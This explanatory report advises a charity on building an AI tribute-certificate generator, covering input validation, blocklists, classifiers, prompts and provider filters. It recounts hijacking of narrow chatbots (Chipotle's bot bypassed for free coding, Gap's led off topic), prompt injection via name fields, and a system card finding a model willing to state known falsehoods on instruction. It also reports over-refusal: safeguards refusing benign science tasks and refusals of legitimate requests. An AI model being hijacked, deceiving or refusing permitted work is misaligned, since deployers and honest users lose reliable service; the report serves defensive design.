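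App design seemed to matter more. The 27 apps that failed the general questions rarely did work outside their own category. Some checked whether a question matched their subject, like a travel app that answered only questions about self-drive tours. Others followed a fixed sequence, like an IQ test with ten set questions, or had a strict format, like an app that returned a picture whatever the user typed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that fixed sequences and strict formats gave strong resistance because they work much like traditional software. The subject checks were weaker because they relied on the model itself, and users could easily get round them.

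The charity's form has both a fixed sequence and a strict format, so it should resist off-task use well. The table suggests that this protection is only partial. On Poe, 16 apps failed the general questions but only 12 withstood every adversarial request, so at least four of those 16 completed a malicious task. The same subtraction gives at least five such apps on AgentBuilder and one on Coze. In total, at least ten of the 27 apps that did not answer a question about the seasons completed a malicious task. An app that only makes pictures can still make a harmful one.

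#### How far the figures apply to a name field

Most of these apps were chat services in which a user could type a long request. A name field is much more restrictive, so the share of name-based generators that people could use for other work is almost certainly below 72%. The researchers also gave each app only one category, so a general assistant could count as exceeding its purpose when it did what its developer wanted. They collected the app data in 2024, and the models have changed since.

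The AI model GPT-4o judged whether each app had completed a task. Three volunteers reviewed 300 of its decisions and found 283 correct, or about 94%. The judge could read only text, so it sometimes accepted a written description of a picture as the picture itself. If an app refused a malicious request, the researchers tried twice more and counted the app as refusing only if it refused all three times. This is a reasonable way to measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it gives a higher success rate for malicious requests than a single attempt would.

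The study didn't measure how often an app accepts an offensive name while doing its intended task. Its main test checked whether apps would do tasks outside their purpose, but a slot-filling generator usually causes harm by doing its intended task with a name it should have rejected.

### Newer models

Some later models are much better at staying on task. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set models up as 21 narrow assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They asked each assistant 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects, then repeated the questions after an AI model had rewritten them to look like the assistant's normal business.

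Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 99% of both the plain and the disguised questions in English, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but only 63% of the disguised ones. Smaller models varied more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 99% of the plain questions and 37% of the disguised ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the plain ones.

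A charity might well choose a small model, because writing a tribute is easy and small models are cheaper. It would then also have to check how often the model refuses legitimate requests. GPT-4o mini refused more than 90% of off-topic questions, plain or disguised, but also 35% of legitimate ones. At that rate, about 35,000 of the charity's 99,500 honest visitors would get no tribute.

Lei and colleagues found that some models did better when the user's text was followed by a reminder to focus on the original instructions. With this reminder, Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused far more disguised questions, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 97% to 57%. A deployer therefore has to test an instruction on the exact model it plans to use.

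The study also found that Llama 3.3, playing a human resources assistant, refused 69% of disguised questions. After it had answered one, it refused only 3% of those that followed in the same conversation. A form that starts a new conversation for every submission prevents visitors from asking these follow-up questions. The charity would lose this protection if it added a box for asking the model to revise the tribute.

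The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are already out of date. None of the test questions resembled a name. They tested whether a model would answer requests outside its assigned task, but visitors who enter a dictator's name want the model to perform that task.

### Narrow assistants used for other work

Off-task use also happens outside laboratories. In He's study of the Rednote translator, a small share of the comments contained instructions to the model instead of text to translate. The platform later restricted the practice. Zhang and colleagues describe the episode as the first real-world exploitation of this kind through a social media app. They note that outsiders could use this method to run their own work on a powerful model while the platform pays for it.

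Customer service chatbots have also been led off topic. The Information reported that Sierra, a chatbot supplier, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone persuaded Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. One of the reporters then tried two other companies' bots, and the one on the website of Glean, which sells AI search software, recommended two or three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people. The reporter's own test is better evidence than a screenshot, although it covers only a few questions.

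In March 2026 people posted examples of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot answering programming questions. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer worked out how Chipotle's web page communicated with the service behind it, and another used this to connect the bot to a coding program. Chipotle then changed the service to prevent this. If the account is right, a length limit only on the web page would not have stopped the developers, because they bypassed the page.

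The Chipotle story deserves some caution. Gizmodo says the bot dates from 2020 and runs on an older conversation system called Amelia, which makes its reported skill at Python surprising. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) relies on a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, a company whose products help businesses test their chatbots. Neither article quotes Chipotle. The evidence about Amazon is a little stronger, because Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, gave CX Foundation another example of Rufus going off topic.

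All of these services accepted at least a full question and returned free text. Jacobs advises companies to "enforce scope at the product level, not just in the prompt". A certificate form already does much of this if the charity's server also enforces the length limits. A programmer looking for free help would gain almost nothing from a 20-character field and a two-sentence answer.

### Dangers inside the intended task

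Off-task use costs the deployer money and can embarrass it. In January 2024, a customer with a missing parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). The same article describes a more expensive failure at Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told a customer about a policy that didn't exist, and he sued and won. He had asked about the airline, so blocking all off-topic conversation would not have prevented the mistake.

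Adidas's shirt generator had a very narrow purpose. Nobody could have used it to write code or a poem, but it still produced a welcome message for the username @InnocentHitler.

A narrow purpose can even make a bad input more harmful. A general chatbot given a murderer's name can explain who he was or ask what the user wants, but the charity's template can only thank him, under the charity's logo. A narrow task can also make a dangerous request harder to recognize, as when Pak'nSave's recipe tool used cleaning products as ingredients.

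Suppose 50 of the charity's 500 abusive submissions try to use the model for some other task. Perfect protection against off-task use would stop those 50. The other 450 would look like ordinary requests, and the charity would issue the certificates unless another check caught them. That protection also wouldn't stop the model from inventing achievements for honest supporters, because the charity set it up to write about supporters' achievements.

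## Deciding what the field accepts

Input validation can control whose name goes on the charity's certificate, which a narrow purpose alone does not. The options range from the strictest, offering no text field, to the loosest, accepting whatever people type and having somebody read the names before the certificates go out.

### No free text

The charity could print "Thank you for your support" on every certificate and never ask for a name. Nobody could then insert a dictator's name, an advertisement or a command. This is a serious drawback for a certificate, since supporters want to see their names on it. Many other tools repeat a name that nobody would miss if it were left out.

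For confirmation emails, for example, Naked Security's *How web forms can steal your bandwidth and harm your brand* (2019) advises organisations to reuse nothing from the sign-up form except the email address. An organisation has no good reason to greet someone by name before it has confirmed that the address is theirs.

Apostol reports in *Robinhood Phishing Emails Target Users via Account Creation Flaw* that attackers used a field on the trading platform Robinhood to insert web-page code into the company's genuine account emails, which then showed false security warnings. Robinhood removed the field only after the attack.

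### A list of accepted values

With an allowlist, visitors choose from values the charity has already read. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety best practices* notes that a validated dropdown, such as a list of films, can be more secure than an open text field. It also recommends returning results from a vetted set where possible, instead of generating new ones. With a menu of 1,000 first names, the charity could generate every tribute before launch and have someone read them all. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take less than six hours, and no model would need to run when a visitor used the page. The server would have to enforce the menu, as with length limits.

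Accepting only names on a list disadvantages people whose names are missing. In 2013 Coca-Cola sold bottles with common first names on them, and Techdirt's *Coca Cola Realizes Custom Bottle Labels Involve Moderation Issues* describes the anger of some who felt left out. People in Israel noticed that there were no Arabic names. Coca-Cola's Swedish operation said that the local Muslim community had asked for its names to be left off, but customers could not have known that from the shelf. A list of the most common names in a country will nearly always omit more names from its minorities than from its majority.

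An allowlist also approves values one at a time. If the charity offered 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames in separate menus, visitors could make a million combinations, too many for staff to review. Blizzard, the maker of the online game World of Warcraft, had a similar problem with free text. In *WoW Forever Beta* (2026), a notice to testers of a new edition of the game, an employee wrote that two-part names had allowed "new levels of creativity" and that some players had lost their access because of how they used them.

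Allowlists suit ingredients better than names. A supermarket knows which foods it sells, and customers won't feel insulted if the field rejects turpentine. Even with only allowed ingredients, the model could still write a recipe that undercooks chicken.

### Limits on length and characters

Most deployers will want visitors to type their own names, so they need rules for what visitors can enter. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* tells developers to check user-controlled data against an allowlist of characters or words and a length limit before adding it to a prompt, and to leave it out if it fails. One concern is zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen but still reach the model. The length limit hinders attacks that need a long set-up, such as a story in which the model plays a character without rules.

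OpenAI similarly advises limiting how much text a user can enter, to help avoid prompt injection, and limiting the length of the model's answer, to reduce the chance of misuse. Neither company says how much these limits help. Input limits cannot stop injection completely, because a short field can still hold a short command.

A sensible rule for the charity would accept up to 20 characters, limited to letters, spaces, hyphens, apostrophes and full stops. That excludes the angle brackets used in web-page code, the slashes and @ signs used in addresses, and all digits and emoji.

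A rule like this can be too narrow. A developer who allows only the letters A to Z excludes Zoë and José, along with everybody who writes their name in Arabic or Chinese. A length limit below 22 characters would force Alexandra Papadopoulos to shorten her name. Consumerist's *Sorry Miss Butt, Your Name Is Illegal* (2009) printed a complaint from a Canadian woman called Janet who could not register for the Air Miles loyalty scheme because the form rejected her surname. She first suspected the punctuation in her city's name, St. John's, which had caused trouble on other websites, but removing it did not help.

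### Links and phone numbers

A web address or phone number in a name field is almost never part of a name, and it can turn the deployer's email into somebody else's advertisement. Scammers did this with OpenAI's invitations in 2026, and Naked Security describes an earlier version that the Russian security company Dr.Web had noticed. In that version, a scammer signs up to a company's mailing list with the victim's email address and enters a sales pitch and a link as the name. The company's confirmation email then begins with "Hi" and the pitch, and passes the technical checks on its sender.

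A scammer can send a link without inserting any code. Croll's *Prevent Links in Text Fields to Foil Spammers* (2019) points out that Gmail and Apple Mail turn anything resembling a web address into a link. Software that removes web-page code will therefore still send a working link if it accepts "example.com" as plain text.

Croll proposes a rule that rejects any text containing "http" or two words joined by a full stop. He calls the rule naive and warns that it will produce false positives. It would reject "J.R. Patel", for example, because a full stop joins the J and the R. He also suggests adding a space after each full stop instead, which breaks the link and only changes the name to "J. R. Patel". In *List bombing*, the marketing software company Optimizely goes further and suggests blocking special characters or full stops in name fields, though it concedes that this is not foolproof.

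Phone numbers need the same treatment, even when the tool sends email only to the person who filled in the form. *Trusted, Signed, Still Malicious* (An, 2026) describes scammers who apparently set up a Zoom account whose name was a message about an order. Zoom emailed that name to an address the scammers controlled, and they redirected the email through their own mail server to the victims. It still showed Zoom as the sender and passed the checks. Scammers could use the same trick on a charity that emailed certificates only to confirmed addresses, because they can confirm an address of their own.

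A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, would only slow this down, as Naked Security's author told readers who asked why the article had not recommended one.

A field for personal names can reject digits and web addresses and still accept almost every real name. Someone named Robert Shaw 3rd can write "III" instead. The bank Revolut bans telephone numbers and web addresses from the text that customers have printed on their cards, according to its *Why was my card personalisation rejected?* A field for corporate sponsors is harder to protect, because some company names contain digits, such as 3M, or are web addresses, such as Booking.com.

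### Blocklists

The developer of a blocklist must decide what to put on it and how the software should compare it with what people type. The table shows three ways of applying a list containing only the word "butt".

| Name typed | Reject if the whole name matches | Reject if any single word matches | Reject if the letters appear anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butt | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
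| Janet Butt | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Ann Butterworth | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| B.u.t.t | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Coca-Cola seems to have used whole-value matching in 2021, when it let customers write their own labels of up to 36 characters. Benveniste reported in *Coke's make-your-own label fail* that the tool rejected "Hitler" but accepted "I am Hitler". Techdirt inferred from this that the filter was blocking entire phrases. The Daily Dot similarly found that the tool blocked "Nazis" but accepted "Nazis rule". However, Techdirt lists "Nazis" among the terms the tool accepted, so Coca-Cola may have been changing its list of blocked terms while people were testing the tool. The company said that a word's appearance in the preview did not mean it had approved the word for printing.

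Blizzard made the opposite mistake in October 2026, when players began reserving names for the finished game. According to Output Lag's *WoW* (2026), a bug made the software reject every name containing "con", which would rule out Connor, Constance and Conrad. Players reported that it refused "Connie" and "frogmage", the latter apparently because it contains "gm". Several said that names containing real slurs went through. Blizzard keeps its list of restricted names, such as those of major characters in the story, separate from its profanity filter, so the bug does not explain the slurs.

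A general list of rude words will also miss jokes like the "diabetes" label on the Nutella jar. The Drum's *Coca Cola accused of trying to ban embarrassing personalised 'Obesity' bottle* (2015) reports that somebody completed "Share a Coke with..." with "obesity". The deployer has to think of such words by reading its own template and imagining the worst way to finish it.

### Normalisation

The last row of the table shows why software should simplify a name before comparing it with a blocklist, a step programmers call normalisation. If someone types "B.Ü-7t", the software changes capitals to small letters and removes the accent, which gives "b.u-7t". It then replaces digits with the letters they resemble, so that the 7 becomes a t, and deletes punctuation and spaces. The result is "butt", which is on the list. The software should also delete zero-width characters and replace look-alike letters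 from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", with their Latin counterparts. It makes all these changes to a copy and prints the original, so a name like "Zoë" keeps its accent.

People disguise words in these ways. The Daily Dot reported that one Twitter user got blocked words past Coca-Cola's filter by adding spaces. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a gaming platform popular with children, found altered spellings, abbreviations or substitutes in most of its examples of profanity. Those examples came from chat, but Schlegel's *Youth Radicalisation in the Gaming Sphere* (2025) found deliberate misspellings in many far-right usernames on the same platform.

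Normalisation does not convert text from one script to another, so a deployer that accepts several scripts needs blocklist entries in each. Schlegel also found that Roblox blocked the names of certain dictators and war criminals in Latin letters, while games described in Arabic letters let users play the same people. Accepting only one script excludes supporters who write their names in another.

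Normalisation also creates false positives. Without the space, Deb Utting contains "butt". Software that checks for near matches to catch misspellings will flag the surname Hiller, which is one letter away from Hitler. A developer can limit the damage by rejecting exact matches automatically and sending looser ones to a more careful check.

### Whether a list would have saved the Swedish campaign

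After the Moderate Party's tool produced a video for Adolf Hitler, 404 Media argued that a blocklist would easily have prevented it, since video games and online services all keep one. That is right for the names TV4 typed, because a list that matched the words Hitler, Amin and Breivik would have stopped all three.

Video games are a less reassuring comparison. In *Hateful Usernames in Online Multiplayer Games* (2023), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, examined how well games control usernames. The study followed a letter from members of Congress asking game companies how they dealt with hate and extremism. Several companies replied that they used filters. One of them, Innersloth, avoided much of the problem by giving players under 13 random names.

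ADL's researchers tried to register 34 hateful terms as usernames in two games. Ten of the terms were white supremacist, ten were directed at LGBTQ+ people, six were antisemitic, three were misogynistic, three were racist and two were ableist. Call of Duty: Warzone accepted 52% of the terms, or about 18. In Fortnite, 82% (28 terms) were available or already registered.

The Fortnite figure is hard to interpret because, for many terms, the game's only response was that the name was "already in use". This could mean that a player still had the name, or that the company had since banned the player or changed the name. ADL counted all of these as failures because somebody had managed to create the name at some point, so a company that removed every such name the next day would have received the same score.

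A charity could not use either percentage as the miss rate for its own form. The researchers picked the terms because they were hateful, and included newer and coded ones that a general list would probably lack. Each term accounts for about three percentage points, so a slightly different selection could have changed the results noticeably. The researchers tested only two games, chosen partly because registration was simple. They also tried no legitimate names, so a game that rejected every name would have earned a perfect score.

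The audit also counted existing usernames in five games that contained any of about 30 terms. This has the same weakness as matching letters anywhere, since "ree", an ableist taunt that ADL gives as an example term, also occurs in Green and Freeman. The screenshots are stronger evidence than any count, because they show players in matches using names such as "HeilHitler", which could be put on a blocklist without any knowledge of coded language.

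Other investigations found similar names but didn't measure how often a form accepts them. In January 2022, according to the Jersey Evening Post, the Centre for Analysis of the Radical Right found more than 100 racist and far-right profile names on Fortnite, and social media profiles named after Adolf Hitler and other mass killers. Schlegel's newer study covers 350 posts and profiles from between April and June 2025, but the researchers were looking for extremist material, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of names is extremist.

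A list would therefore have prevented the headline the Moderates got, but might not have prevented a similar one. A journalist who finds that "Hitler" fails will try another spelling, then a less famous murderer, then perhaps the victim of a well-known crime. ADL itself concluded that preventing offensive names takes more than a list of terms, because terms change meaning and new ones appear. The charity should still have a list, because it costs little and blocks the name a bored visitor is most likely to try.

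### Honest names that match

The Air Miles form showed Janet the error "There are illegal words in your input text", and she eventually worked out that it was rejecting her surname, Butt. She then tried Balls, Death and Cockshott, all real surnames, and the form accepted every one. The filter had blocked a genuine customer while allowing names that its author would probably have wanted to stop.

Newser's *Coca-Cola Runs Into Issues With Its Make-Your-Own Label* reports that a user of Coca-Cola's 2021 tool found that it apparently rejected "Mohammed". This was one person's test, but few false positives could affect more people. Atlas Obscura's *Why Did 'Share a Coke' Blacklist These 24 Countries?* found that an earlier version of the tool refused the names of 24 countries. Excluding country names from a name field can also block people called Chad, Georgia or Jordan.

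Benveniste found that the 2021 tool rejected "Black Lives Matter" and "Gay Pride" but accepted "White Lives Matter". Coca-Cola did not explain why, and to customers the result looked like the company's opinion. Someone may have added terms to the blocklist because they often appear in arguments or abuse, without considering the people who use them about themselves.

### A classifier or an AI model as the judge

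A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score text, for instance from 0 for harmless to 1 for abusive. The deployer picks a threshold and rejects any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also rejects more harmless names. OpenAI offers a free moderation service of this general kind and says developers may prefer to build a filter suited to their own use.

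Newer systems can apply a rule written in ordinary language. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg uses one called CoPE, made by the company Zentropi, to apply the hate speech rules of nine online platforms to sample statements. CoPE takes a rule and a statement and returns yes or no, with a confidence level. Karg warns that it can misread a rule.

This approach suits a slot-filling generator because the charity can have the model judge the name and the template together. The rule might be "Reject this if a reasonable person would be offended to see our charity thank the person named". A model trained on a wide range of text will recognise a murderer who is not on any list, and it has a fair chance of recognising that Connie and Janet Butt are only names. It cannot tell whether a particular Priya Raman is alive, so it cannot prevent someone from making an "In loving memory of" certificate for a living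 person. The model also receives whatever the visitor typed, so an attacker can include instructions to it.

There is little evidence on how well software judges names. *Namespotting*, a study of 329,000 Reddit users, used software to label usernames as toxic and compared the labels with how people behaved. About 40% of users with toxic names behaved toxically, against about 30% of those with neutral names. The labels were therefore related to behaviour, but the comparison does not show how many names the software labelled wrongly. Most users with toxic names did not behave toxically, which is also a reason for the charity to judge the certificate and not the person.

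More is known about chat. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that even advanced systems produce many false positives on new slang and miss many disguised words. A name gives a classifier less context than a chat message, so there is little reason to expect better results on disguised names. The paper adds that large models can be too slow and expensive for live chat. Speed matters much less to the charity, whose visitors can wait a second or two for a certificate.

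### What a 1% error rate costs

Suppose the charity's filter catches 80% of abusive names and rejects 1% of honest ones. Of the 500 abusive submissions, it stops 400 and misses 100. Of the 99,500 honest ones, it rejects 995. Honest submissions therefore make up 995 of its 1,395 rejections, or 71%.

This happens because honest visitors vastly outnumber abusive ones, so a small percentage of the honest group is still a lot of people. If *b* is the share of submissions that are abusive, *c* the share of abuse the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

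share of rejections that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* = 0.005, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01, this is 0.004 / 0.01395, or 29%. The table shows the effect of changing one of the three numbers while keeping the total at 100,000 submissions.

| Situation | Abuse stopped | Abuse missed | Honest names rejected | Correct share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 400 | 100 | 995 | 29% |
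| Filter catches 95% of abuse | 475 | 25 | 995 | 32% |
| Filter rejects 0.1% of honest names | 400 | 100 | About 100 | 80% |
| 5% of submissions are abusive | 4,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 81% |

Reducing the false positive rate greatly increases the share of rejections that are correct, while catching more abuse barely affects it. The last row could describe the week after a newspaper writes about the tool. The filter appears much more accurate, but it hasn't changed, and it misses ten times as many abusive names.

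An average of 1% also doesn't show who is affected. A filter that rejects the surname Butt will reject every member of the family every time they try, while most other supporters will never learn that the charity has a filter.

The harm depends partly on what happens after a rejection. In a 2021 message, Coca-Cola admitted that "sometimes we mess up" and told customers whom to contact, which is kinder than accusing them of using illegal words. The charity could also follow Salesforce's rule and leave the name out. Janet Butt would then receive a certificate thanking "our supporter", which is disappointing but better than an error message. Any visible response helps an abuser work out when to try a different spelling, and ADL's researchers relied on this kind of feedback for their tests. The charity should probably accept that for the sake of the 995 honest people.

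### Human review

A human reviewer can consider things that no list contains, but reading every name takes time. If a volunteer spent ten seconds on each of the charity's 100,000 names, it would take 278 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. Reading only the 1,395 rejected names would take less than four hours. The volunteer could then accept most of the 995 honest supporters among them, but would not find the 100 abusive names that the filter had already accepted.

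Review is easiest when the product takes time to make anyway. Coca-Cola could describe its web filter as a first step because it still had to print and ship a bottle. Revolut tells customers why it rejected a card design and reviews the design again if they resubmit it. If review delays a certificate until the next day, a visitor who expected to download it immediately may not come back.

Reviewers also make decisions that people dispute. In September 2026 Blizzard said that its developers had individually reviewed the names they acted against, and that customer service could not help with appeals. About 20 other discussions on its forum link to the announcement, many started by players who said they had lost access for no reason or over a name they had used for years. Some may have had names that deserved a ban. Without an appeal, neither the players nor Blizzard had a good way to find out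 which decisions were wrong.

Reviewers who agree on the facts can still reach different decisions. In December 2008, a ShopRite supermarket in New Jersey refused to write a three-year-old boy's name on his birthday cake. CBS News' *Store Won't Make Cake For "Adolf Hitler"* confirms that his name really was Adolf Hitler Campbell. His mother said in Fox News' *Little Adolf Hitler denied birthday cake at New Jersey grocery store* that his parents then got a cake from a Wal-Mart in Pennsylvania. A charity volunteer who knew the name was genuine would still have to decide whether to print it on a certificate thanking him. The cake would be seen by party guests who know the boy, but the certificate would carry the charity's logo to people who had never heard of him.

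## What the model does with the value

A model can refuse a name only if the software sends it to the model, and ordinary code may print the name without involving the model. Anyone approving a generator should therefore ask the developer to mark every place where the value appears in the finished product and say which program puts it there.

A developer can also withhold the name from the model. The charity could ask the model for two sentences addressed to "[NAME]" and have its own code fill in the placeholder afterwards. Because the model never receives the contents of the name field, it can't invent a career for Priya Raman or follow a command typed there, but it also can't reject a name such as Adolf Hitler.

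Since these tributes would not depend on the name, the charity could generate 50 in advance, have somebody read them and stop using the model. That is probably the best design for a plain thank-you. A tool needs to send the name to a model only when the text must depend on it, as in a poem that plays on the sound of the name.

### A name, a cheerful instruction and nobody to ask

A model that does receive the name has very little to judge it by. The prompt "Write two warm sentences thanking this supporter:" describes the person as a supporter of the charity who deserves thanks. It doesn't include who typed the name, whether the person named knows about it, or who will read the certificate.

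In December 2024, Entrepreneur reported that ChatGPT, when asked about David Mayer, replied that the name could refer to several people and requested more context. That reply is sensible in a chat, where the user can provide the context, but on a certificate it would appear under the charity's logo, addressed to a supporter who has no way to answer.

The instruction also makes the model more likely to write something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, found that the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a developer's instruction to state things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. Writing a warm tribute to a stranger is a similar case. The company's reviewers also noticed that in long conversations the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. When the user only fills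 in a form, the model has no chance to find this out.

The right response depends on the template as much as on the name.

| Template | Name typed | Likely meaning | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you certificate | Priya Raman | Harmless | Write |
| Memorial certificate | Priya Raman | Ambiguous, because she may be alive | Write neutrally, with no details of her life or death |
| Poster announcing that somebody stole from the till | Priya Raman | Abusive | Decline |
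| History flashcard | Adolf Hitler | Harmless | Write |
| Badge for the cast of a school play | Adolf Hitler | Ambiguous, because it may be a role | Write neutrally, with no praise |
| Thank-you certificate | Adolf Hitler | Abusive | Decline |

A memorial certificate for a living person is harmful even if the writing is neutral. Nearly any real name on the poster would make it an accusation against someone, so the problem is the template itself, and the deployer should not offer it.

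The table also assumes that the model recognises the name. It may not recognise the name of a man remembered in one town for a killing, and even if it does, the name alone doesn't show whether the user means him or an innocent namesake.

### Writing the prompt

A better prompt for the charity might read: "A member of the public typed the name below. Your text will appear on a certificate with our charity's logo. Thank the person for their support in at most two sentences, and say nothing else about them. Decline if a reasonable reader would be offended to see us thank someone with this name."

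The opening sentences supply the missing context, and the last one lets the model refuse, which the one-line version did not. The ban on other statements probably helps most, because the model can invent achievements even when an honest supporter requests a tribute.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends adding clear examples, including some of situations the developer does not intend. The charity could include one example in which the model declines a dictator's name and another in which it writes for Janet Butt. The model may not follow such instructions, and the security study of popular AI apps found that their effect varied greatly between models.

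### How often current models refuse

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests and on requests about sensitive subjects that deserved an answer. Both sets covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them through its API, which developers use to build a model into their own products, with no instructions added. It also ran them on its chat site, claude.ai, where the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) includes safety rules.

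| Model | Harmful requests it helped with, API | Harmful requests it helped with, chat site | Legitimate requests refused, API | Legitimate requests refused, chat site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt cut the miss rate to about an eleventh of its previous level, but it also made the model refuse roughly one legitimate request in 300. If the charity's generator refused legitimate requests at the same rate, about 340 honest supporters would get no tribute.

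A charity that uses the API with a one-line prompt gets none of the chat site's safety rules. Its results are therefore likely to be closer to the weaker API results unless it writes its own rules. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic encourages API developers to write such rules.

Small models, which a charity is more likely to pay for, have also improved. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. It refused one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%), but with a sample of that size the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%. At those rates, the model would refuse between a handful and about 1,800 of the charity's honest supporters.

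Anthropic's tests don't measure how a model treats a name in a template. Their harmful requests ask for something that breaks Anthropic's rules, such as help with illegal drugs or false information about how to vote, so the model can usually find the harm in the request itself. If a user enters "Adolf Hitler" into a template for thanking a supporter, the prompt contains no such request. A model could score 100% on the tests and still write the tribute.

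The company also graded responses differently from how a deployer would. It counted a response as harmless if it did not help with the harm requested, and it graded strictly, so some of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. A deployer would also count an embarrassing response as a failure, even if it helped nobody do anything dangerous. Still, the figures show that a good current model seldom refuses a request just because the subject is sensitive, so such a model is unlikely to turn away many people called Butt.

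The figures also go out of date quickly. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Filters that the provider adds

Model providers may run filters around their models, and Anthropic ran the tests above without its own. A deployer can therefore see refusals that tables of model behaviour don't predict.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

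Refusal rates behind that average varied widely by subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, because the safeguards flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity.

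Names seldom resemble biology questions, so the charity could expect few such blocks, but a recipe or cleaning-tips generator might see more. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. A deployer whose software reads only the response would not notice that the text came from a different model, possibly one it had never tested.

Providers also change these filters after launch. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The change helped honest users, but it means that a model can behave differently in June and in September under the same name. A deployer that had relied on the stricter filter would have lost some protection without changing its own code.

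### The names ChatGPT could not write

Users discovered the best-known provider filter for names around the start of December 2024, when ChatGPT proved unable to write "David Mayer". When asked who he was, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted what it had written and showed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt, for any purpose, so even a request for a thank-you note to a David Mayer would have failed.

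The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza also had the same effect. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been arrested for bribery. Turley, a law professor, had objected to accusations of sexual harassment that ChatGPT invented. Zittrain, another law professor, said that he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him and did not know why it happened.

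OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said of David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and fixed the problem. It did not comment on the individual cases, and the other five names still produced errors after the fix. The word "tools" and the sudden end of a half-written answer both suggest that a separate filter blocked the name, rather than the model refusing it.

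If the filter was meant to stop false statements about particular people, it was crude, because many people can share a name. The New York Times describes a David Mayer who taught theatre in Manchester and died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the professor spent his last years with blocked payments and disrupted travel. OpenAI would not say whether the watch list was connected to ChatGPT's error. Turley complained that the company had falsely accused people and then "effectively erased" them.

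Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, notes that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's API. The charity's generator would use the API, so it would have kept issuing certificates to every David Mayer. But a volunteer who pasted a list of supporters containing that name into ChatGPT would have got an error, which could have stopped the work for everyone on the list. Entrepreneur mentions a theory from the technology site Ars Technica that attackers could use such names to interfere with the chatbot.

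A charity worried about false claims can take the gentler approach of forbidding, in its prompt, any statement about the supporter beyond thanks. If the model complies, the generator can make a certificate for Brian Hood without making false claims about him.

### Refusals that became the product

In January 2024 Amazon's website offered a chest of drawers whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request". The name also cited OpenAI's use policy and ended in "-Brown", presumably a colour that the seller's software had added to the model's output.

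Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, found several more examples. The title of a recliner was a refusal on the grounds that the request encouraged unethical behaviour. The description of a hose included an apology for being unable to use trademarked brand names. The listing for a set of garden chairs contained an unfilled template instead of a refusal, with "our [product]" described as suitable for "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]".

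ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024) found similar titles on eBay and explained that sellers were generating thousands of listings at once and publishing them unchecked. Amazon removed the listings Tangermann had reported and said it was improving its systems. OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024), an entry dated 12 January in a public record of AI incidents, confirms the episode.

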